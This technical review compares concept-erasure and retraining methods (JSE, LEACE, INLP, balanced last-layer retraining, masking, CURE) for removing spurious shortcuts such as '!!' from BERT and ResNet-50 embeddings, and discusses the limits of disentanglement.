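A contradiction classifier can stop relying on "!!" even if the marks are not perfectly erased from the embedding, as long as it can detect contradiction without the marks changing its answer. Holstege and colleagues measured how close the linear methods come to this goal on one text dataset and two image datasets. JSE was clearly the best of them on images, but on text it left much of the shortcut in place.

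### The experiment

They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image network that turns a photograph into a vector of 2,048 numbers. It had already learned to classify objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each dataset and each value of p, they fine-tuned five models, applied the removal methods to each and averaged the results. The main-task and spurious labels are uncorrelated in all three test sets, although the Waterbirds set contains more landbirds than waterbirds.

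The text and image experiments differ in more than the kind of data:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,775 | 4,500 | 50,000 |
| Conflicting examples at p = 0.9 | about 480 | 450 | 5,000 |
| Dimensions kept by principal component analysis | 300 of 2,048 | 300 of 2,048 | 100 of 768 |
| Passes through the data in fine-tuning | 100 | 50 | at most 10, with early stopping |
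| Weight decay of the final linear classifier | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

*Weight decay* is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, like the one discussed for SPLINCE.

### Worst-group accuracy at p = 0.9

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.40% | 55.32% | 49.70% |
| JSE | 87.77% | 74.36% | 63.42% |
| INLP | 71.80% | 57.40% | 48.13% |
| RLACE | 57.41% | 57.20% | 61.15% |
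| LEACE | 61.11% | 59.64% | 67.63% |

JSE beat the next-best removal method by 16 percentage points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA, but was 4 points behind LEACE on MultiNLI. The standard errors range from 0.4 to 3.1 points.

Because the three tasks differ in difficulty, each loss given here is relative to the same method's result at p = 0.5. As p rose to 0.9, JSE lost nothing on Waterbirds, 6.5 points on CelebA and 18.0 points on MultiNLI. LEACE lost 26.4 points on Waterbirds and 22.9 on CelebA, but only 13.8 on MultiNLI. RLACE also lost least on MultiNLI. Whether removal works worse on text therefore depends on the method. JSE and INLP did worse there, while LEACE and RLACE did somewhat better, although they still lost a lot.

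Adversarial removal failed on both images and text. On images, the adversary's accuracy fell below 55%, which researchers commonly count as success, but worst-group accuracy was 70.19% on Waterbirds and 57.04% on CelebA, about the same as after standard training. On the text dataset MultiNLI, Holstege and colleagues could not get the adversary's accuracy that low while keeping main-task accuracy high, even after extensive tuning, so they report no score.

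Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. Grad-CAM maps showed that the Waterbirds classifier relied mainly on the bird after JSE. After INLP, it treated the water behind a waterbird as evidence for a landbird and mislabelled the image.

JSE has limits on images too. At p = 0.95, its worst-group accuracy was 83.30% on Waterbirds and 71.08% on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues suspect that estimation noise is the cause, since only about 240 conflicting Waterbirds images remain at this correlation. Removing two spurious concepts was also harder than removing one. In a CelebA experiment where sex and glasses were both correlated with hair colour, removing only glasses raised the worst-group accuracy for glasses from 64.0% to 74.2%, while removing both concepts raised it to only 69.0%. However, the smallest of these groups had just 30 test photographs.

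### Opposite errors with the same average

On MultiNLI at p = 0.9, JSE and LEACE have almost the same average accuracy, but their errors fall in opposite groups:

| Group | JSE | LEACE | RLACE | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction, no "!!" (aligned) | 93.94% | 69.39% | 69.33% | 56.45% |
| No contradiction, "!!" (conflicting) | 73.97% | 91.77% | 93.70% | 58.26% |
| Contradiction, no "!!" (conflicting) | 63.42% | 90.15% | 88.90% | 50.64% |
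| Contradiction, "!!" (aligned) | 88.18% | 68.05% | 61.15% | 54.54% |
| **Average accuracy** | **79.88%** | **79.84%** | **78.27%** | **54.97%** |

After JSE, the classifier is 22 points more accurate on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones. This is under-removal, since the classifier still treats the marks as evidence of contradiction. After LEACE, it is 22 points less accurate on aligned pairs, because erasing the marks from correlated data has turned them into evidence against contradiction, which is over-removal. The two methods look the same if only the averages are compared.

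LEACE's average accuracy is slightly above 78%, the highest possible on a balanced test set after perfect erasure at p = 0.9. The "!!" marks must therefore still have some of their original influence on the predictions. If the marks were as correlated with contradiction in the test set as in training, the classifier would label 62% of the pairs with "!!" as contradictions, but only 37% of those without. Some influence can remain because LEACE's guarantee does not cover the classifier's yes-or-no answers on new pairs.

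INLP reached its near-equal accuracies by destroying most of the information about contradiction. Up to p = 0.7, it gave almost the same accuracies as standard training, so it had removed little of the shortcut. Its average accuracy then fell from 83.9% at p = 0.7 to 66.6% at p = 0.8. A small change in the data thus took INLP from removing too little to removing far too much, and a practitioner whose validation data had the same correlation might not notice either problem.

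### The same text without a learned shortcut

The clean BERT model, fine-tuned only on pairs without "!!", helps separate the effect of text from the effect of fine-tuning on a shortcut. The architecture, task and spurious concept were the same as in the main experiment. Of the removal methods Holstege and colleagues applied to this model, only JSE did not reduce its accuracy.

JSE can therefore find directions in BERT's [CLS] embeddings and delete them without harming the contradiction classifier. This suggests that its trouble in the main experiment comes from what BERT learns from correlated data, not from a general property of text. But a method that deleted nothing would also have preserved the clean model's accuracy, so the result is good evidence that JSE did not remove too much and weak evidence that it removed the marks completely. Removing too little was JSE's main problem on the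 ordinary fine-tuned model.

### Balanced retraining as a diagnosis

Refitting the last layer without deleting anything from the embeddings can show whether the removal methods or the embeddings cause the poor results. Balanced retraining gives the four groups equal weight, so "!!" no longer predicts contradiction in the new layer's training data. If the embedding contains a direction that encodes contradiction without the marks, retraining should favor that direction.

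Holstege and colleagues applied balanced retraining to the same kind of fine-tuned embeddings. Its worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Standard training, p = 0.9 | Balanced retraining, p = 0.9 | Balanced retraining, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.40% | 87.62% | 87.27% |
| CelebA | 55.32% | 77.92% | 80.85% |
| MultiNLI | 49.70% | 68.75% | 82.72% |

Refitting one layer repaired all the damage from the correlation on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was still 14 points lower than at p = 0.5 after refitting. A better removal method alone may therefore not be enough on text, since even a classifier that could use the whole embedding and had labels for both concepts did poorly.

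Balanced retraining also made much the same errors as JSE. The table below gives the accuracy on aligned pairs minus the accuracy on conflicting pairs, in percentage points, for MultiNLI:

| p | Standard training | JSE | Balanced retraining | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | −6.5 |
| 0.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 9.2 | −12.0 |
| 0.8 | 24.9 | 15.4 | 14.1 | −17.1 |
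| 0.9 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 20.9 | −22.2 |

On Waterbirds at p = 0.9, the difference was 20.0 points after standard training, 0.7 after JSE and −0.5 after balanced retraining. BERT relied on its shortcut much more than ResNet-50 did, so there was also more reliance to remove.

The LEACE results suggest that a linear classifier can separate contradiction from "!!" in BERT's embedding. If both concepts lay on a single direction, LEACE would have deleted it and accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Instead, the linear classifier trained after LEACE detects contradiction fairly well. The exclamation marks lower its contradiction score but raise the JSE classifier's. Both scores are weighted sums of the same original embedding, so some weighted average of the two is a linear score on which the marks have no net effect.

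We can roughly estimate the accuracy of this average by assuming that each classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in every group. JSE's accuracies of 91.1% on aligned pairs and 68.7% on conflicting ones then put its average scores 1.34 and 0.49 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold. LEACE's accuracies give almost the same two numbers, but with the larger one for conflicting pairs. If we scale the two classifiers' scores to the same standard deviation and average them, the effects of the marks cancel, and the average score in each group is about 0.91 standard deviations on the correct side. Averaging cannot increase the standard deviation, so accuracy should be at least 82% in both kinds of group. Accuracy at p = 0.5 was about 85%.

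Holstege and colleagues did not test such a combination, and real scores may not be normally distributed. The difference between the two classes would also bring worst-group accuracy somewhat below 82%. But the calculation suggests that a better linear layer exists than the one balanced retraining produced.

### Why balanced retraining may miss the better layer

Weight decay could explain much of the shortfall. For MultiNLI, Holstege and colleagues selected a value of 1, the largest they tried and 100 times the value for the image datasets. They used it both for balanced retraining and for the classifiers fitted after concept removal. Consider the partly entangled embedding again:

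z = (a + βs)u + γsv.

The weights u − (β/γ)v cancel the effect of the marks. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, their squared length is 101, compared with 1 for u alone. A strong penalty on squared length therefore keeps the classifier close to u, so most of βs remains.

In the limit of very strong weight decay, the weights of the balanced classifier point along the difference between the average embeddings of contradictions and non-contradictions. The marks can then change the score only if they also move embeddings along that direction. The 20.9-point difference after balanced retraining is therefore still evidence for the conjecture that the two concepts overlap after fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that the overlap is impossible to undo. The difference is almost zero at p = 0.5 and grows with p, which is consistent with the conjecture. The effect of weight decay also depends on the scale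 of the embeddings, so the best check would be to repeat balanced retraining on MultiNLI with little or no weight decay.

The choice of data for refitting also matters. Holstege and colleagues refitted the last layer on the same examples they had used for fine-tuning. If BERT has memorized the conflicting training pairs, the new layer has few errors to correct on them, even though BERT still gets new conflicting pairs wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that refitting on held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training data. They also recommend discarding examples until all groups are the same size, instead of sampling the small groups more often.

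Neither choice prevented a full recovery on Waterbirds, where ResNet-50 had been trained for 100 epochs. Discarding examples did not help on MultiNLI either, with a worst-group accuracy of 65.14%. But in that test Holstege and colleagues still reused the training data and kept the same weight decay.

### Last-layer retraining on other data

Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining under more favourable conditions. They discarded the last layer of a fine-tuned network and fitted a new one to a held-out set with groups of equal size. They repeated the fitting on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, which lets the classifier drop irrelevant features.

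They used the original versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, with negation as the spurious concept in MultiNLI. They also used CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Its main-task concept is whether a comment is toxic, and its spurious concepts are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. The table compares the worst-group accuracies with those of group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group:

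| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining helped on both text datasets, matching group DRO on CivilComments and closing about three quarters of the gap to it on MultiNLI. Final accuracies are lower on text than on images, but so are group DRO's, so a badly weighted last layer is not the only reason. CivilComments also has 16 overlapping groups, which makes it more likely that at least one has low accuracy.

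Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across four image and two text datasets, no method designed for robustness beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Most of the benefit of these methods seems to come from how the last layer weights the features.

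This result makes it less likely that standard training does unusual damage to text features. But the robust methods were trained on the same correlated data, so their features might overlap as well. The MultiNLI results of Holstege and colleagues at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 are more informative because they compare models trained on data with and without the correlation.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Izmailov and colleagues found a linear relationship between a model's ordinary accuracy and its worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI is about 83%, compared with 98% for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, so a lower worst-group accuracy is to be expected. But difficulty cannot explain why accuracy on the same task falls as p rises. Some image tasks are also hard. On a dataset of satellite photographs labelled by land use, Izmailov and colleagues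 reached a worst-group accuracy of 50% at best.

### What image networks know before fine-tuning

Pre-training may give the image experiments an advantage. ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so ResNet-50 can recognise many birds before it is trained on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to use features it already has. Before fine-tuning, BERT's [CLS] vector contains little that is useful for detecting contradiction, so BERT has to learn the features it needs while the shortcut already explains most of the labels. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pre-training greatly affects the quality of the features that image networks learn.

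Kirichenko and colleagues found further signs that the bird features survive fine-tuning. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. When the training set contained no images that conflicted with the correlation, worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the grey ones. A model trained with uncorrelated backgrounds reached 94.7%.

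This test has no equally good version for "!!", because a text without the marks has the other value of the spurious concept, whereas a grey background is neither land nor water. At p = 0.9, BERT has learned that missing marks suggest no contradiction, so deleting them from a contradiction replaces one misleading cue with another.

Kirichenko and colleagues also observed that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is evidence against a strong non-linear mixture. But overlap is still possible, because a single direction that contains a + βs also produces a score that is the sum of two parts.

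Pre-training cannot fully explain the good results on images. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples. At 95% and 99%, a refitted last layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained without the digits. It recovered much less only when the digit always matched the label and the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are far harder to distinguish than the digits. Contradiction is also far harder to detect than "!!", but at p = 0.9 BERT had 5,000 conflicting examples to learn from.

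### Other differences between the experiments

Sample size is unlikely to explain JSE's trouble on text. BERT had about ten times as many conflicting training examples as ResNet-50, which should have made the two concepts easier to separate. The larger sample may have hurt INLP, which also got worse with more data in the artificial test.

Principal component analysis kept a similar share of the dimensions for BERT (13%) and ResNet-50 (15%). Holstege and colleagues also ran JSE on the full ResNet-50 embeddings for Waterbirds and found little or no difference. They report no such check for BERT. If the reduction had removed a weak second direction for the marks there, both JSE and balanced retraining would have done worse.

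The effect of early stopping is harder to predict. Holstege and colleagues stopped fine-tuning BERT after the first pass through the data that brought no improvement. This makes neural collapse less likely, so it should help preserve a separate direction for the marks. But BERT probably learns the marks before it learns to compare two sentences, so using validation data with the same correlation to decide when to stop may leave the contradiction features underdeveloped. One could test this by saving BERT after each pass and applying the same removal methods to each version.

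The artificial marker, "!!", also limits how far the result applies. Holstege and colleagues avoided negation because they doubted that its association with contradiction is spurious. The distinction drawn by Joshi and colleagues implies that some contradictions depend on negation, so even a perfect method for removing it should lose some main-task accuracy. Removing "!!" should lose none, so in this respect the experiment makes text easier than it often is in practice.

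However, the marks may also make the task harder, because they are the same two characters every time, so BERT can learn them very quickly and come to depend on them heavily. Natural shortcuts in text vary more in their wording. The negation results of Kirichenko and colleagues don't show which effect is larger, because their version of MultiNLI has three labels and a different correlation. Last-layer retraining also leaves negation in the embedding, so it can lower the shortcut's weight without losing evidence that the classifier needs.

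The image datasets differ in similar ways. Waterbirds has pasted backgrounds, which are as artificial as "!!". CelebA has natural photographs, and even at p = 0.5 standard training was 6.5 points more accurate on its aligned groups than on its conflicting ones. JSE lost nothing on Waterbirds but lost 6.5 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so its performance varies considerably even between image datasets. With only one text dataset, we can't tell how much of the remaining difference is due to text.

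### Entanglement in image embeddings

Image embeddings can also be entangled. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2023) studied Waterbirds with several pre-trained image networks. They found that the spurious features were difficult to remove even when fully known, because the representation was entangled. They then trained a linear autoencoder, a network that re-encodes an embedding with a linear map and reconstructs the original from the result, to separate the main-task features, the spurious features and everything else. Removing the spurious features from this encoding significantly improved worst-group accuracy.

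A linear map cannot separate two concepts that share a single direction. The autoencoder's success therefore suggests that the concepts overlapped only partially, as LEACE's result does for BERT. These networks were also pre-trained, so concepts can be entangled without fine-tuning on a shortcut.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, also describe the embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, as entangled. Their method looks for concepts without using labels:

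1. Find the main directions in which the image embeddings vary.
2. Rotate these directions so that each image has a large value on a few of them and values near zero on the rest. The directions stay perpendicular to each other.
3. Interpret each direction by finding the text descriptions whose embeddings have the largest values on it.

On Waterbirds, removing the directions identified as background raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. Like JSE, the method relies on perpendicular directions, but it finds them without using the main-task or spurious labels, so a correlation between those labels cannot directly tilt a probe. The method would work for "!!" only if the exclamation marks accounted for enough of the variation in the embeddings to have their own direction. After fine-tuning at p = 0.9, the direction of greatest variation might instead mix contradiction with the marks.

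If image embeddings are entangled too, entanglement alone cannot explain why JSE did better on images. Its performance also depends on how much the concepts overlap and whether each has a separate direction strong enough to use. Neither study measured these factors in a way that allows comparison with BERT.

### Evidence from other text models

Linear erasure can work well on text embeddings from models that have not learned the unwanted concept as a shortcut. When Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove language from MiniLM's embeddings of Swiss court summaries, the share of French and Italian texts with the correct counterpart among their ten nearest neighbours rose from 14.6% to 54.5%. In both text and images, MANCE best preserved concepts that had little correlation with the erased one. Correlation between the concepts may therefore matter more than whether the data is text or images.

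Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on two more fine-tuned text models, with more natural concepts. They used BERT for the biographies and the multilingual E5 model for the toxic texts, and classified E5's average over all tokens instead of a [CLS] vector. LEACE and SAL did worse than SPLINCE at strong correlations in both cases, so their losses on text are not limited to "!!" or to the [CLS] vector. These experiments did not include JSE, and the only image experiment applied the projections to raw pixels, so they provide no second comparison between text and image embeddings.

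*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) still uses ResNet-50 for the standard image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT-base for the standard text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

Tests on larger language models have addressed different questions. Holstege and colleagues left the output layers of the Llama models unchanged when they tested SPLINCE, and the MANCE experiments used models that had not first been fine-tuned on a shortcut. A closer test would be to fine-tune a current language model and a current image model at the same values of p, then compare JSE, LEACE and balanced retraining for each group. Larger models may need to change less to learn the task, which could leave the two concepts further apart, but they could also learn "!!" as quickly as BERT did.

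## Training the model to keep the concepts in separate parts

The removal methods so far edit embeddings after training has mixed the concepts. Holstege and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that different training might separate the concepts better. As an example, they cite *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021), which gives each concept its own part of BERT and its own embedding.

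A direct way to test whether such training works is to train a probe for the spurious concept on the main-task embedding, using balanced data. If the probe does no better than chance and main-task accuracy stays high, the model has separated the concepts. Better accuracy on conflicting examples is not enough to show this, because refitting the last layer can improve accuracy without changing the embedding.

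### One mask for each concept

Zhang and colleagues freeze all of BERT's pre-trained weights and learn two *masks*, arrays of zeros and ones that switch off parts of the network. One mask is for the main-task concept and the other for the spurious concept. Running a text through BERT once with each mask produces two embeddings.

The masks cover the last six of BERT's twelve layers. In each linear layer, a mask M can act on either the weights W or the input h:

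- Masking weights, h(W ∘ M), switches off individual connections.
- Masking hidden units, (h ∘ M)W, switches off whole units.

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones in small steps, so the method stores a real number for each entry of the mask. The entry is 1 if this number reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method computes the gradient for the binary mask and applies it to the stored numbers, which is called the *straight-through estimator*.

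The training data consist of triplets. If sentiment is the main-task concept and film genre the spurious one, x₀ could be a positive review of a drama, x₁ a positive review of a horror film and x₂ a negative review of a drama. The loss for the main-task embedding is

max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + α, 0).

The loss for the sentiment embedding is zero only if x₀ is closer to x₁, which has the same sentiment, than to x₂, which has the same genre, by at least the margin α = 2. The loss for the spurious embedding, which represents genre, swaps x₁ and x₂. Where labels are available, a classifier on each embedding also learns to predict the label for that embedding's concept. A final penalty counts the positions at which both masks are 1, to reduce how much of BERT they share.

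None of these losses requires the spurious concept to disappear from the main-task embedding. Suppose the embedding is c(a + 0.5s)u, where a = ±1 is the main-task concept, s = ±1 is the spurious concept, u is a fixed unit vector and c is the scale. Two texts that differ only in the spurious concept are c apart, and two that differ only in the main-task concept are 2c apart. The triplet loss is therefore zero once c reaches 2, although the spurious concept still moves the embedding half as far as the main-task concept. Frozen weights limit how much the masks can rescale the embedding, but the loss allows this solution.

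Similarly, the overlap penalty keeps the masks from sharing connections, but two separate sets of connections can both detect genre, and both masks receive the same output from the first six layers.

### How much the masks separate

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on reviews of dramas and horror films, and on tweets labeled for toxicity (the main task) and the author's self-reported race, Black or white (the spurious concept). Earlier work had found that classifiers tend to label African American English as toxic. The main-task and spurious labels agreed in 85% of examples in both training sets, while the test sets were balanced.

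Leakage was measured by freezing each model and training a small network on balanced data to predict the spurious label from the main-task embedding. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Genre leakage | Toxicity accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 82.3% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.5% | 85.5% | 70.4% | 93.0% |
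| Adversarial removal | 86.8% | 80.3% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Masked hidden units | 88.0% | 79.0% | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| Masked weights | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 59.8% |

Masking weights reduced leakage without lowering main-task accuracy. It separated the concepts fairly well for race but far from completely for genre. When genre was the main task, a probe could still predict sentiment with 73.0% accuracy, compared with 86.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the margin to 5 lowered the probe's accuracy slightly, to 70.3%.

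In the same table, race was easier to predict after fine-tuning on the correlated tweets (93.0%) than before (76.8%). This fits the gradient argument that a concept which predicts the label becomes more prominent in the embedding, but it does not show whether race and toxicity share a direction.

Masking also helped the worst group. Here are the worst-group accuracies for sentiment at three training correlations:

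| p | Fine-tuned BERT | Adversarial removal | Masked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| 0.75 | 72.0% | 76.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.85 | 69.3% | 72.0% | 77.0% |

As p rose from 0.5 to 0.85, fine-tuned BERT lost 16.7 points and the masked model lost 8.3, so masking halved the loss. The exact gap is uncertain because fine-tuned BERT's average accuracy at p = 0.85 is reported with these results as 84.3%, about three points below the figure in the leakage comparison.

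It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the masks. With two binary labels, the other two texts in a triplet are always conflicting when x₀ is aligned. If x₀ is a random training example at p = 0.85, about 62% of the texts in the triplets are conflicting, compared with 15% of the training set. This rebalancing could improve worst-group accuracy without any masks. Zhang and colleagues write only that the fine-tuned baseline minimises "the loss" over BERT's weights, so it is unclear whether the baseline was also trained on the triplets.

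Their experiment on syntax and meaning gives a clearer comparison, because one baseline fine-tuned all of BERT with the same triplet loss. They made the triplets without human labels. To get a sentence with a similar meaning but different syntax, they translated the original into Czech and back. To get one with similar syntax but a different meaning, they replaced the original's content words with other words that BERT predicted as likely.

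The masked syntax embedding was better than the baseline's at predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree and its top-level phrases. As intended, it was also much worse than BERT's original embedding at detecting particular words and judging similarity in meaning. The masks therefore seem to contribute something beyond the triplets. But this experiment did not involve a misleading correlation, so it does not show how much the masks contribute when there is one.

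### CURE: reconstructing the content without the concept

Controlled Unlearning for Robust Embeddings (CURE) instead adds small networks on top of a frozen language model. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, designed it for shortcuts that involve a topic, such as a classifier learning that reviews about food are positive. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o names the main concept of each review in one word and merges these words into a smaller set of concepts. A classifier then learns to predict the concept from the embedding z.
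2. A *content extractor* turns z into a new vector, z_c. Its training pushes the concept classifier, which stays fixed, towards giving every concept the same probability. At the same time, a *reversal network* tries to reconstruct z from z_c, and the extractor's loss includes the reconstruction error. The two networks take turns training.
3. A debiasing network g maps both z and z_c into a new space, with the loss max(0, 1 − cos(g(z), g(z_c)) − M). If M is 0, the two results must point in the same direction. If M is 0.2, a cosine of 0.8 is enough, so g(z) can keep more of the concept.
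4. The main-task classifier trains on g(z).

CURE can also strengthen a shortcut with a loss that pushes g(z) and g(z_c) apart. This could be useful if the model will only be used on data with the same correlation as the training data.

The reversal network prevents the extractor from deleting everything. When Kocak and colleagues left it out, a RoBERTa model's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 91.5% to 79.8%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the extractor had mapped all reviews to similar vectors, which the concept classifier could not tell apart.

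But reconstruction also works against removal. If the reversal network could recover z perfectly from z_c, the original concept classifier could predict the concept from the recovered z as well as before. Kocak and colleagues found that both losses converged, and took this as a sign that concept and content are not completely entangled. The losses may instead have converged because the extractor stored the concept in a form that the fixed classifier doesn't recognise. The eraser of Simai and colleagues avoids the conflict between reconstruction and removal by giving its decoder the spurious label separately.

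The table gives accuracy on test reviews in which sentiment and concept are balanced:

| Model | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, CURE | Yelp, fine-tuned | Yelp, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.67% | 84.00% | 89.75% | 92.00% |
| MPNet | 79.33% | 81.50% | 89.00% | 90.75% |
| RoBERTa | 78.83% | 83.50% | 89.25% | 91.50% |

The headline gain of 10 points in F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, occurred only with RoBERTa on IMDB. On that dataset, DistilBERT gained about two points and MPNet one.

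CURE adds about 3 million parameters to RoBERTa's 125 million. Training takes about 59 milliseconds per review instead of 11, but using the model takes about the same time as before. RAZOR, a method that has GPT-3.5 rewrite the training texts, takes over 600 milliseconds per review in training and was less accurate than CURE on the balanced IMDB reviews. CURE's figures do not appear to include the time GPT-4o takes to label the concepts.

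These results show that accuracy improved, but they don't show that the representations are separate, because Kocak and colleagues did not train a new probe to look for the concept in g(z). They also describe a last step that trains g and the classifier together on the main-task loss alone, which could bring back part of the shortcut.

Even the accuracy gains are only indirect evidence that CURE reduces the use of shortcuts. The training reviews cover the concepts most strongly linked to sentiment, and the test reviews cover the concepts least linked to it. If food is among the training concepts, the test set would contain few or no negative reviews of food, which are the examples most likely to reveal the shortcut. CURE may instead have made the classifier better at handling unfamiliar topics.

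### Why some supervision is unavoidable

Kocak and colleagues call CURE unsupervised because it needs no human annotation, but GPT-4o supplies its concept labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a method without any labels faces a basic limit.

Suppose that two independent factors, a and s, generate the data, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

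b₁ = (a + s)/√2 and b₂ = (a − s)/√2.

The variables b₁ and b₂ each mix the original factors a and s, but they are also independent and have the same distribution as a and s. A model could generate exactly the same data from b₁ and b₂ by first converting them back to a and s, so no amount of data can determine which pair is correct.

Locatello and colleagues extended this to any number of independent factors with a probability density, including ones that are not normally distributed. There are always infinitely many ways to remap the factors so that the data look the same but each new factor depends on all the old ones. An algorithm that is given only the data must therefore fail to separate at least one of these sets of factors.

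Despite the theorem, separation without labels may still be possible in practice, because real data have structure and a network's architecture may favour the right factors. But it then relies on assumptions that must be correct and must come from outside the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that whether a representation counts as separated can depend on the measure of disentanglement.

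### Correlated labels make separation harder

The theorem concerns independent factors. When factors are correlated, a model that assumes independence can fit the data better by mixing them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and height. A model with independent dimensions fits such data better if one dimension encodes overall size and another encodes how the two measurements differ. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such a model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

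They confirmed the effect in a study of 4,260 models trained on images. In one dataset, they correlated the size of an object with the camera's viewing angle. Their entanglement score for this pair was 0.38 at the strongest correlation, against 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. Refitting the two mixed dimensions with 100 labelled images lowered the score to 0.17, but 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. At a weaker correlation, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, almost the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

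Labels for both concepts do not guarantee separation either. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, show this with two quantities that have a correlation of 0.8. A linear model sees a noisy measurement of each and has to estimate both. They compared three training objectives:

| Objective | Weight on the quantity's own measurement | Weight on the other measurement | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
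|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict both quantities | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the two parts independent | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them independent given either quantity | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained on labels alone, the model uses each measurement to reduce noise in its estimate of the other quantity. This helps only while the two quantities remain correlated. Forcing the two parts to be fully independent is worse, because the quantities themselves are not independent. The model then has to overcorrect, and the resulting negative weight of −0.46 resembles the reversal of "!!" after LEACE.

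*Conditional independence* avoids both errors. For contradiction and "!!", it would allow the two parts of the embedding to be correlated across all texts, but not within the contradictions or within the texts that contain "!!". This is similar to training INLP's probes on texts from only one main-task class.

To apply the idea to neural networks, Funke and colleagues divide the embedding into one part per label. They take two examples that share a label and combine that label's part from one with the remaining parts from the other. They train a second network to distinguish these combinations from real embeddings, and train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

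On CelebA photographs in which most men smiled and most women did not, a model trained only with labels misclassified 49% of the non-smiling men. Also training it for conditional independence reduced this to 25%. The embeddings also scored better on several disentanglement measures computed on uncorrelated data. Funke and colleagues tested the method only on images and artificial data, but it seems a good candidate for BERT because it addresses the correlation more directly than CURE or the masks do.

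### Other ways to split a text embedding

Some methods use other information about the text instead of labels. *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models* uses pairs of paraphrases, which share a meaning but often differ in syntax. These pairs provide one side of Zhang and colleagues' triplets. Natural pairs for contradiction and negation would be harder to find because the two are related in meaning.

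More recent work divides embeddings into finer parts:

- *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) uses supervised dictionary learning to break token embeddings into interpretable components, and then studies how averaging the tokens combines these components into a sentence embedding.
- *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) divides language model embeddings into several short vectors, each for one kind of meaning, and compares them with brain activity.
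- *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) groups sentences by the role that a kind of word plays, such as animals as the ones who act. It tests with classifiers whether each group occupies its own region of the embedding space.

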